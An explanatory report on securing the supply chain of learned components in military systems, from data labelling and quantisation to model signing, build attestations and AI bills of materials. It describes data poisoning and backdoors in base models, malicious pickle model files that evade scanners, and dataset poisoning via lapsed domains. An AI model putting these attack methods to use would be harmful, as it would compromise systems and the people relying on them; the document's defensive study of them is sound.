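# Supply-chain security and the assurance of updated machine-learning components in defence systems

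## What a fielded learned system is made of and how it gets updated

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such components to find mines in sonar images, for instance, or to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Training sets the component's weights, the numbers that determine which output it gives for which input. Surroundings change, and opponents change them on purpose, so the owner of a learned component has to retrain or replace it while the larger system stays in service. The sums involved have grown quickly: Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, put the Pentagon's dedicated portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has styled itself the Department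 of War since September 2025.)

A military buyer of such a component has to consider its supply chain, which consists of the data, base models, code, tools, hardware and suppliers that contribute to the delivered system. Any of these may introduce a fault, accidentally or deliberately. The buyer also needs assurance, which means both justified confidence that the system does what it should and the work of producing the evidence for that confidence. An update raises both concerns again, because the new weights have their own provenance and the existing evidence is about the old ones.

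### A surveillance aircraft and a coat of paint

Suppose an army flies small surveillance aircraft, each with a camera and a modest chip. A model on the chip draws a box around each vehicle in view and attaches a label, such as "military truck" or "civilian lorry", and a confidence between 0 and 1. When an aircraft has a link, it sends the boxes to an operator. This works well enough for a year, until the opponent repaints its trucks and detections drop. A contractor retrains the model on pictures of the new paint, and the army sends the new version to the whole fleet.

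The aircraft is invented, but similar repainting has happened. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described Russian army trucks painted in two new patterns, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, which cover most of the vehicle down to the tyres. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that Ukraine would have to retrain its classifiers on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the paint and force Ukraine to retrain them again. Nobody has publicly shown how well the paint works. Newdick notes that it may not affect infrared cameras, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Retraining on many images of striped trucks might produce a model that relies on the stripes,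 and testing it only on such images would not show how well it now recognises plain green trucks.

### From the first picture to the aircraft

The first step is collecting data. Some of the images come from the army's own flights, and the rest come from allies and vendors. Ukraine has opened a platform called Avengers Labs to defence companies, with five million frames of drone footage that come mostly from its battle-management system, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) finds that whoever controls collection or preprocessing can typically affect any property of the raw data. In joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that a checksum only verifies a dataset against its source, so it misses any change made before publication. The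 opponent can also influence the data by choosing what to place in the camera's view.

Someone must then mark and name every vehicle. In September 2025, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, awarded its largest labelling contract to date to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the contract has a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) reports that the same company offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage for training, so one supplier can provide both footage and labels. An annotator who marks a few hundred army trucks as civilian lorries, carelessly or on purpose, passes that error on to the model.

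Developers usually start from a base model that a company or university has already trained on general pictures, rather than from random weights, and train it further. Lugo and Davis observe that these upstream weights can carry the effects of poisoning (corrupted training data) or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) into a fielded system. The model file itself can also contain malicious content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which such files repeatedly appeared on popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them.

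Training runs the labelled pictures through the model many times and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. A contractor or a government laboratory does this, largely with software libraries that other people maintain. In 2024 an attacker compromised one published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. An intruder at this step could also change the training settings, the mix of pictures, or the pictures set aside for testing. Tampering with the test pictures is especially troublesome because every later comparison depends on them.

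The trained model is usually too large or too slow for a small aircraft, so an engineer compresses it for the onboard chip. The common method, quantisation, replaces each precise number $x$ with a small integer $q = \mathrm{round}(x/s)$, where the scale $s$ must let 256 integers cover the whole range of values. The conversion tool picks $s$ by running a few hundred calibration pictures through the model. *AIPC* (2026), which covers deployment to Qualcomm chips, reports that accuracy can fall badly if those pictures differ from what the camera will deliver.

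*CucumberVision at the Edge* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this problem in a greenhouse cucumber detector. Compression reduced the detector from 41.7 to 11.1 megabytes and made it run 2.4 times as fast on a small computer, but it no longer detected anything. Its output held pixel coordinates and confidences in one block, so both shared the same scale $s$. If coordinates run to 640, for example, $s$ is about 2.5, and every confidence between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. The team got the detector working again by leaving the final stage uncompressed.

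Conversion can also change a model's decisions while barely affecting its accuracy, which makes the damage harder to notice. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran public models through four widely used conversion tools. Strict full-precision conversions changed no decisions, but the 8-bit image models that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of theirs. On 7,854 images, one compressed model corrected 102 errors, introduced 114 and gave a different wrong answer on roughly a hundred more, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.15 of a percentage point. Two builds of that model made with different calibration images disagreed on 3.4 per cent of images, so whoever chooses the calibration images is also a supplier. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and used everyday images, so the exact rates may not hold for aerial images of trucks.

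Porting a model to a new chip can also introduce ordinary bugs. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), one model for grading damaged buildings lost 0.31 points of detection score on its new chip, and another lost 3.24. The developers attribute the larger loss to faulty porting of one component, not to the lower numerical precision.

An integrator, often the main contractor, then packages the weights with the code that resizes each picture, the list of labels, the confidence below which the system discards a box, and any written prompts the model takes. Malicious code added to the package can run as soon as a user loads the file. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), integrity checks mostly cover program files and rarely cover text such as templates and configuration. Changing that text can alter the system's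 behaviour while leaving the weights intact. On the surveillance aircraft, for example, raising the discard threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would hide most trucks from the operator.

Delivery depends on the military's own networks. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reported that operators of the US Navy's underwater drones used to pull the software out of the vehicle, mail it to engineers and get it back six months later. By 2024 the Navy was sending retrained mine-detection models to drones when they surfaced, and officials told Bloomberg that the wait had fallen to under a week. File size matters on a low-bandwidth radio link, where 42 megabytes takes much longer to send than 11. An attacker might swap the file in transit or resend an old one. Part of the fleet might also miss the transmission and keep using an outdated model.

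Once the aircraft is in use, the operator controls its settings but not the scene, which the opponent controls. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that recognition models often rely on very specific features of an object, which makes them brittle when someone covers those features. An opponent can therefore use paint to attack a model without any access to the supply chain.

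### Kinds of update

"Update" is a loose word for several different acts, and each disturbs a different part of the package.

| Update | What changes on the aircraft | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights, after a full training run on an enlarged or corrected set of pictures | Untouched |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights, after a short run that starts from the existing model and uses a small set, such as a few thousand striped trucks | Untouched |
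| A supplier's new base model | The starting weights, and so everything that developers trained on top of them; sometimes the structure of the network | Untouched only if the structure stays the same |
| Compression or recompiling | The precision of the numbers and the machine instructions for the chip | Source code untouched, compiled file different |
| New prompts, settings or reference data | Instructions, thresholds, label lists, or a stored library of known vehicles | Untouched |

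An army that tracks changes only in its program code would therefore have no record of a retraining, a fine-tuning or a new threshold. A supplier's new model adds another difficulty, because the supplier chooses when to release it and may describe only the gains. For example, Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* reports that the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision announced a version that detects more than 30 types of object, while its predecessor had dealt mainly with heavy equipment. A user who cares about heavy equipment would still want to know whether the new version detects it as well as the old one.

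### Why reading the code says little

A learned component can be written as $y = f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the picture, $w$ the weights and $y$ the boxes and labels. The code defines $f$, a long series of multiplications and additions that many unrelated models share. Everything specific to trucks is in $w$. Retraining replaces $w$ with a new set $w'$ and leaves $f$ unchanged, so a reviewer who compares the code of the two versions, as they would for ordinary software, finds no difference.

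Reading the weights does not help much either. Even the cucumber detector has about ten million of them, judging by its file size, and the largest models have billions. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concludes that a human auditor cannot judge from a model's code whether the model is safe or reliable, and that design and code reviews may reveal little evidence of existing dangers.

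The committee also stressed that a small change $\delta$ in the input can cause a large change in the output, so that $f(x+\delta; w)$ carries a different label from $f(x; w)$. The label is the class with the highest score, so when two scores are close, a small change can swap them. In one of Rane's pictures, the original model scored golden retriever at 0.14 and cocker spaniel at 0.12, and compression alone reversed the order. Adversaries can also compute changes that no human would notice, and these often work on several models with the same task. A correct label on one picture is therefore weak evidence that the model will label very similar pictures correctly. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for particular networks, but they are hard to scale to large ones.

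The same committee found that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to AI-enhanced software. The aircraft's radio software, file loader and update program are ordinary code, so reviewers can find the same kinds of flaws in them as in other conventional software.

### Approval before and after fielding

Test and evaluation is the formal process a defence ministry uses to measure a system before and after fielding. For the aircraft, testers might park known vehicles on a range, fly over them at different heights and times of day, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. The model's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it did well enough.

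Authorisation to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a military network. It concerns intruders and leaks rather than the model's accuracy, so an aircraft could hold a valid authorisation even if its model detected no trucks at all.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The claim might be that the aircraft finds nine in ten military trucks by day in open country. It would rest on the range results, the origin of the training pictures and the reasons for thinking that the range resembles the front. If the weights change, someone has to check which of these still support the claim. Re-assurance means restoring confidence after such a change.

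### What is special to defence

Banks and online shops also retrain models as fraudsters adapt, but armies face faster and better-funded opponents. Innovation cycles at the Ukrainian front last months and sometimes weeks, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. A six-month approval may therefore clear a model built to recognise paint schemes the enemy has already abandoned.

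Armies also get few labelled outcomes. The aircraft's operator may never find out whether a shape under trees was a truck, whereas a shop soon learns whether a customer bought a product. Even a large archive of annotated footage mostly records what annotators believed they saw.

Secrecy limits what a buyer can inspect. According to UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat*, Ukraine lets Britain and Denmark train and test models on its combat data inside a secure environment but does not let them download the data. They can therefore field a model without holding the images it was trained on.

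Recognition is put on board partly because connections break. Ukraine developed drones with machine vision because jamming cut the link to the operator, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The same jamming can keep a drone from reporting its errors and from receiving updates to fix them.

### Six views on what to do

One view is that secure software practice, with signed files and a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's software parts), also works for learned components with modest additions. A second view is that data and weights need their own records, in an AI bill of materials that also lists datasets, base models and training settings. Others hold that every update must be tested again, because nobody can tell in advance which behaviour it has changed. Advocates of assurance cases think that much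 of the earlier evidence can still be used after an update, provided there is a structured argument for why it applies. Some engineers would rather limit what the learned part can do, using hand-written rules and a run-time monitor (a separate program that checks the component as it operates and can override it). A sixth view prioritises speed, with developers sending out fixes quickly, watching the model in service and returning to an earlier version if the new one does worse.

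## The view that secure software practice carries over to learned components

Most of a system that contains a learned component is ordinary software, and an attacker who wants to replace the weights in transit has to get past that software first. Supporters of this view therefore think that existing software security practices will provide most of the protection a learned component needs, with a few additions for the model file.

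The National Academies made this case for defence in a 2025 study requested by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The committee, drawn from universities, defence research and commercial software firms, based its case on Finding 5-1, that ordinary assurance practices extend to software with AI in it. The committee judged that AI was changing too fast for specific advice, so it kept to advice it expected to outlast the changes, such as preferring automatically verified evidence to manually vetted documents. If a contractor states in a letter that it has scanned its code, somebody has to vet the letter, whereas a program can compare the signed output of the scan with the delivered code at every release. An army that updates a model weekly can run that comparison for each update, but it can hardly have an official read a new letter every week.

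The committee wanted developers to produce evidence of security as they work, update it whenever the software changes, and have tools review it often. It did not think that testing alone or a supplier's general maturity could establish security. It recommended that the Pentagon base security assurance on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government already required these practices of commercial suppliers, but the committee found no such requirement for the Pentagon's own programmes. For the most critical parts, it also favoured formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. On the aircraft, the update program would be a good candidate, because it is small and controls which weights the aircraft will run.

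The committee attached large caveats. It warned that reviews of a network may yield little evidence, and it asked the Pentagon to sponsor a follow-on study of AI as a part of systems and as a tool for building and verifying them. The National Academies chapter describes no trial of ordinary assurance practices on a trained network, so Finding 5-1 is expert judgement. It supports the claim that learned components need these practices, but not the stronger claim that the practices are enough.

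### Signing a model and checking it on the aircraft

Because nobody can tell by inspecting a set of weights whether someone has altered it, Google (2025) recommended that developers sign their models.

Signing relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The usual one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight in the model changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. The signer also needs a private key to make signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. For the model retrained on striped trucks, the process could go as follows.

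1. The contractor's signing program computes a hash $h_i = H(F_i)$ for every file $F_i$ in the package, including the compressed weights, the label list and the thresholds. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, $M$.
2. It signs the manifest with the private key, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, M)$.
3. It enters the signature in a log that accepts additions but no deletions, and receives a proof that the entry is there.
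4. The army sends the files, manifest, signature, certificate and proof to the aircraft together. The radio link does not have to be trustworthy.
5. The aircraft's update program checks the certificate against one that technicians installed on the ground. It then checks the signature and the log proof, and recomputes every hash. If anything differs, or the package contains a file that the manifest does not list, the aircraft keeps its old model.

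The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, now has a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that sits beside the model and covers weights, configuration files and datasets as a single unit. Because one signature covers the whole package, an attacker can no longer raise the aircraft's discard threshold in transit unnoticed. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it.

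A private key that stays in use for years is a target for theft. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, therefore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and then signs the model, and a log stores the signature and certificate. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. If someone at the company reads the log, it is also hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed.

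The proof that an entry is in the log is small enough to send over a poor radio link. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, and the proof for one entry among $N$ needs about $\log_2 N$ hashes. For a billion entries that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, and the aircraft can check the proof offline. An army would not want a public log to reveal when it releases new truck detectors, but the OpenSSF format also works with private logs and an organisation's own certificates. However, a private log has fewer outsiders watching for false entries.

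A valid signature does not show that a model is current. Last year's package still has a valid signature, so an opponent who recorded it could resend it and restore a model that misses striped trucks. The update program has to compare the package's signed version number with that of the installed model and refuse anything lower. To return to an earlier model, the army must reissue it under a higher version number.

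### Records of each step before the signature

The final signature protects the package only after signing. An intruder on the contractor's network could replace the weights before then, and the signing program would sign the replacements.

in-toto, an open framework that began at New York University, addresses this with attestations, which are signed statements that a named step turned named inputs into a named output. Each attestation identifies files by their hashes. The project's owner also signs a plan that lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. For the truck detector, the attestations might look like this.

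| Step | Who signs | Inputs, by hash | Output, by hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Contractor's training server | Pictures $D$, base model $w_0$, settings $c$ | Weights $w$ |
| Compression | Contractor's build server | Weights $w$, calibration pictures $K$ | Chip file $q$ |
| Range test | Army test unit | Chip file $q$, test plan $T$ | Results $r$ |
| Packaging | Integrator | Chip file $q$, labels, thresholds | Package $P$ |

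A program then checks that the hash of each step's output matches the hash of the next step's input. If an intruder replaces $w$ with $w^*$ between training and compression, the compression record will contain $H(w^*)$ where the training record has $H(w)$, and the check will fail. The compression record is needed even without an attack, because the chip file $q$ has a different hash from the weights it came from, and a supplier's signature on those weights cannot be used to verify $q$.

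Such records can be trusted only as far as the system that produces them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scheme that Google started and OpenSSF now hosts, grades how trustworthy the records of software builds are. At level 1, a record of the build exists, but a developer could have typed it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build service writes and signs the record. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a malicious training script could not forge the record of its own run.

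Reproducible builds, a check used for conventional software, carry over poorly to learned components. With care, two parties can compile the same source code and get identical files, which lets an outsider confirm a build without trusting the builder. Repeating a training run seldom gives identical files. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Even without tampering, a second run may therefore produce slightly different weights and an entirely different hash. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training but may be worthwhile for a small truck detector. Few buyers could afford to repeat the training of a large base model, so they have to trust its maker's records.

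### Weights swapped in transit and weights that were already bad

Suppose an opponent captures the radio link and sends a fleet of aircraft a model that ignores striped trucks. The hash of the weights doesn't match the manifest, so the aircraft reject the package. If the opponent edits the manifest to match, the signature check fails. If he signs the new manifest with his own key, the certificate check fails. He can still jam the link to keep the fleet on its old model, which may serve his purpose nearly as well.

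Suppose that an annotator labelled several hundred striped army trucks as civilian lorries before training began. The training server correctly records the hash of the faulty picture set, the contractor signs the package, and the package passes every check on the aircraft. The army now has strong evidence that the whole fleet is running exactly the model that the contractor made, but that model is faulty because it was trained on the wrong labels.

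The records help only after somebody notices the missed trucks. The army can then identify every aircraft with the same hash, find the picture set, and check which other models used it. (The next view covers what such a record should hold about the data.) But operators often never learn what they were looking at, so the misses may go unnoticed.

### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding an object, and one of its instructions can call any function named in the file. A legitimate file uses this instruction to reconstruct an array of weights, but a malicious one can use it to run operating-system commands. These commands run while the file loads, before the model processes any input, and with all the permissions of the person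 who loaded it.

A compiled chip file is usually not a pickle, so the danger on the aircraft project is mainly to the contractor, who loads someone else's base model on a training server. An intruder who gains control of that server could replace the weights before they are signed.

Models can be stored in safer formats such as safetensors. A safetensors file holds a header with each array's name, type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers, so it has nothing to execute. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has blocked arbitrary functions by default when loading a model, but an earlier version of this restricted mode had a flaw that let a crafted file run code. Changing the format does not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

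*PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, still used the old pickle format. Estimates of how many uploads are malicious depend heavily on what is counted. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions there and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That figure includes files that could do something dangerous but may not, and it comes from a company that sells scanning. A year earlier another security company, JFrog, had counted only about 100 models with a harmful payload. The two counts used different methods and dates, but they suggest that most flagged files are not attacks.

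Scanners also miss real attacks. Many check for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so attackers look for harmful functions that are not listed. In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu and colleagues found 133 such functions, and even the best scanner they tried missed 89 per cent of them. They also found 22 ways in which common AI libraries load pickles, 19 of which the scanners did not cover at all. Also in 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were deliberately broken. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before the loader reached the error. The scanner failed on the broken file and did not flag it. These results are more than a year old and scanner makers have since fixed some of the gaps, but a list of dangerous functions will always lag behind attackers' methods, so refusing formats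 that can run code is a sounder rule for a military buyer.

### Attacks on the software around the model

Model developers depend on the same public packages as other software developers. In the last week of December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch's daily test versions needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer gave priority to the public index. The attacker's package collected system details and files, including the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The stable releases were unaffected. An installer that required the PyTorch team's signature would have rejected the package.

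A signature check would have been less useful against Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, in September 2025. The worm searched each infected computer for access tokens and used them to publish infected versions of the owner's other packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 500 compromised packages. The releases came from genuine accounts, so a check on the publisher's identity would have passed. Accepting only packages with a record from the project's usual build service could have caught those the worm published directly from a developer's computer. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, so users of hosted models cannot rely on a checksum from the same site as the file and need a signature from the model's publisher.

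AI tools also write a growing share of the ordinary code. The National Academies chapter cites one study in which about 40 per cent of the code generated by an early assistant had known kinds of security weakness. Current tools are much better than the one in that study, but the example shows why people who hold this view cannot assume that the surrounding software is secure.

### The Pentagon's guidance and its new instruction

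The Pentagon has largely taken this view in its own rules. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", meaning the hardware and software that host it. Only the infrastructure layer needs its own authorisation to operate, but a security team has to assess the model and add the evidence to the host system's file. That evidence should include a software bill of materials, the model's source, its training background, and the results of scans and tests.

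A retrained detector on the aircraft will therefore typically not need a new system authorisation. The authorising official can still demand one, and the guide advises one if the update changes the system's risk. This allows quick updates but leaves much to the judgement of whoever decides that the risk has not changed. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although the guide advises them to consider performance figures.

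The guide's tables match security controls to models and to infrastructure. Those for models include provenance, tamper detection and "code authentication", which in NIST's catalogue means checking a cryptographic signature before installation. Two of the controls conflict. One is to keep previous configurations, which an army needs to return to an older model. The other is to remove previous versions after an update, so that an attacker cannot reactivate them. An army could keep old models at its base and delete them from the aircraft, but an aircraft whose link was jammed could not then return to one.

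The guide is advisory, and Pentagon organisations may choose which controls to apply. It does not cover systems already in operation, but it encourages their owners to use it when they make updates.

The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has been in force since 8 September 2026 and is binding unless an organisation obtains an exception. All software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build and security. Developers must use a build process that generates provenance records and attestations, and authorising officials must accept standard evidence from other parts of the department instead of repeating the assessment. This is close to what the National Academies committee asked for. The instruction still requires periodic independent security tests by the government, on the grounds that automation supplies only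 part of the evidence.

It is unclear how far these duties apply to a model's weights. The instruction defines software as computer programs made up of instructions, rules, routines or statements, together with the recorded material needed to produce them. A file of weights is a list of numbers, so a contractor could argue that the definition excludes it. If the definition does cover weights, the contractor's training server needs the same attested build process as a compiler.

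The paragraph on "AI component transparency", in a part of the instruction on AI in software development, has a similar problem. It requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read narrowly, this covers the coding assistant that wrote the aircraft's radio software but not the truck detector. The paragraph also refers to tracing "AI-driven components", which favours a wider reading. It does not require hashes, so a contractor might record "version 3" without identifying the exact file.

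Another paragraph clearly covers the detector. It requires the organisation to set measurable performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", meet them before deployment and monitor them in operation. The instruction leaves the choice of benchmark to other policy and to the organisation. The optional guide has also gained some force, because developers of the department's proprietary software may now use only AI tools that meet its security requirements.

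*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights the rule that developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code. There is no equally clear rule on who is accountable for a model that passed its benchmarks and then failed in the field.

### Origin, integrity and behaviour

The main objection to this view is that a signature proves only who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, not how the model behaves. A detector trained on mislabelled lorries can still have a valid signature. Supporters mostly accept this. Google called signing a first step towards trusting a model, and Sigstore called it a foundation.

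Their better answer is that evidence about behaviour has to be about a particular file. Suppose the army's testers find that a model with hash $h$ detects nine in ten trucks. That result applies to the fleet only if the aircraft are running the model with hash $h$. Running "the same model" is not enough, because two compressed builds of one model can give different answers, as Rane's experiment showed. A test unit can sign an attestation containing $h$ and the test results, and the update program can reject any model that lacks one, so that the aircraft itself enforces an order that no untested model may fly.

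This answer makes testing more useful but no easier. A program can verify that a test took place, which file was tested, and what the score was, but not that the test pictures resemble conditions at the front or that the testers thought to include plain green trucks as well as striped ones. The committee's preference for automatically verified evidence could do some harm if officials come to treat a complete set of passed checks as evidence that the model finds trucks.

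Ordinary software has the same weakness in a milder form. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the company signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers, including US government departments. Once investigators knew where to look, they could read the code and see what it did. A buyer cannot read a suspect set of weights in this way and has to depend much more on tests, which may miss a backdoor. Signing is still worth doing, since even a small onboard computer can hash an 11-megabyte model in well under a second, but the objection is a reason to put more effort into what comes after it.

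## The view that data and weights need their own records

If the retrained detector misses striped trucks, the army has to find out which pictures, labels, base model and training settings went into it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) offers little help because it lists code, and the fault may lie in a few hundred labels even if every listed library is sound. Supporters of this view therefore want a second inventory, an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), covering the data, models and settings that shape how a learned component behaves.

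Guidance on ordinary SBOMs does not fill the gap. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out 17 data fields for all software, including AI. It has no extra fields for AI and lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, so an SBOM for the aircraft could meet the standard without listing any pictures.

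The list of code alone is long. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) chose 48 open-source projects that could together make up a typical AI system and traced their dependencies. They found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, and the real total is higher because they did not follow the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects. Their system includes tools for chatbots and document search, so a truck detector would need much less code. But a contractor could list every package and still be unable to name the firm that labelled the striped trucks.

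In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public set of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and many other models. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, and nobody could list them all.

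### What an AIBOM lists

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cyber agencies from the G7 countries, published a list of contents for such records in May. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, in addition to those in an ordinary SBOM.

| Group | Elements | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Record (10) | Author, version, signature, date, file format and its version, tool and its version, stage of development, links between components | The contractor's record for one release |
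| System (9) | Name, producer, version, date, components, data flow, data use, inputs and outputs, area of use | Camera picture in, boxes and labels out |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, description with lineage, hash, hash algorithm, architecture and size, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence, outside references | The detector and its base model |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, parent datasets and tools, licence | Training, calibration and test pictures |
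| Infrastructure (2) | Supporting software, hardware | Onboard chip and its runtime library |
| Security (4) | Controls, certifications, security contact policy, known vulnerabilities | Signature check before loading |
| Performance (2) | Security metrics, operational figures | Resistance to altered pictures, response time |

The most important of these elements are the model hash, which ties the record to one particular file; lineage, which identifies the model that developers started from; and dataset provenance, which covers where the images came from and how they were collected, cleaned and labelled.

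There are also some odd gaps for a military buyer. The performance group covers uptime and resistance to manipulation but not the share of trucks the model finds. Datasets have a hash but no version number. The working group considered adding a system's degree of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much harm a compromised system could do. It left this out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through other rules.

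All the elements are optional. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different firms to fill in the same way. They propose a shorter list for datasets: name, version or date, location, hash, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator and any supporting documents. Their list for models is similar but includes lineage. They would leave out a dataset's original sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history until the industry agrees on how to describe them.

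A shorter list would be easier to write into a contract, but it has no field for who labelled the pictures. The G7 list includes this under provenance, and it is the field the army needs most in the truck example.

CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used SBOM formats, and both can now describe models and datasets. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and attaches a model card, which summarises its purpose, performance and limits. SPDX describes models and datasets as separate packages and links them with relationships such as "trained on". A program can follow these relationships from one entry to the next, but it can do much less with a link to a web page about the training, which is all the G7 list specifies for some elements.

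### The truck detector's record before and after retraining

A short AIBOM for the aircraft might contain the following entries. The values are invented, and the 256-bit hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Release 1 | Release 2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chip file | a41c… | 7be2… |
| Full-size weights behind it | 90d3… | c15f… |
| Base model | Public detector 5e08…, training pictures unknown | The same |
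| Picture batches | $B_1$ to $B_6$, a hash for each | $B_1$ to $B_6$, plus $B_7$ (striped trucks) |
| Labelling | Firm X | Firm X for $B_1$ to $B_6$, firm Y for $B_7$ |
| Calibration pictures | $K_1$ | $K_2$, which includes stripes |
| Training settings | File $c_1$ | File $c_1$ |
| Label list and threshold | $L_1$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 0.5 |

The two releases would have identical SBOMs because no code has changed, but the AIBOM shows that the new release depends on one new batch, a new labelling firm and new calibration pictures.

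It also records which parts belong together. The detector outputs class numbers, and the label list turns them into words, so using an old list with new weights could mislabel every truck without causing an error. Cesarano and Monperrus describe similar hidden couplings elsewhere. For example, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model) works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and no package manager checks this.

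Now suppose an analyst finds that firm Y labelled several hundred army trucks in $B_7$ as civilian lorries. By then the contractor has made two more models. One is a winter version, fine-tuned from release 2 using only pictures of snow. The other is a smaller model for a lighter drone, trained to imitate release 2's boxes. The army can trace the batch as follows.

1. The analyst enters the hash of $B_7$.
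2. A program searches the records for every set of weights trained on $B_7$ and finds c15f….
3. It searches for anything that somebody made from c15f…, and finds the chip file of release 2, the winter model and the small-drone model.
4. It repeats the search from each of these until nothing new turns up, which adds the winter and small-drone chip files.
5. It compares the chip-file hashes with the list of what each aircraft carries.

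The records form a graph, with an arrow $u \to v$ wherever somebody made $v$ from $u$, and the program collects everything it can reach from $B_7$. A search of the picture lists alone would have found release 2 but missed the other two models, whose developers never used $B_7$ directly. Release 1 does not derive from $B_7$, but reverting to it would restore the original problem with striped trucks.

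The search finds models that the batch could have affected. Testing is needed to determine whether several hundred bad labels harmed the winter model.

The trace works only if the contractor hashes each batch separately. A single hash for the whole picture set changes completely when one picture changes, so two sets that share 99 per cent of their pictures would look unrelated. Finer records take little storage, since a 32-byte hash for each of the five million frames on Ukraine's Avengers platform would take up 160 megabytes.

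For pictures from the web, the hash has to cover the pictures and not just their addresses. Carlini and colleagues, whom Cesarano and Monperrus cite, showed that poisoning a web-scale dataset was practical for $60. An attacker can, for example, buy lapsed domains that a dataset still points to and put different pictures there.

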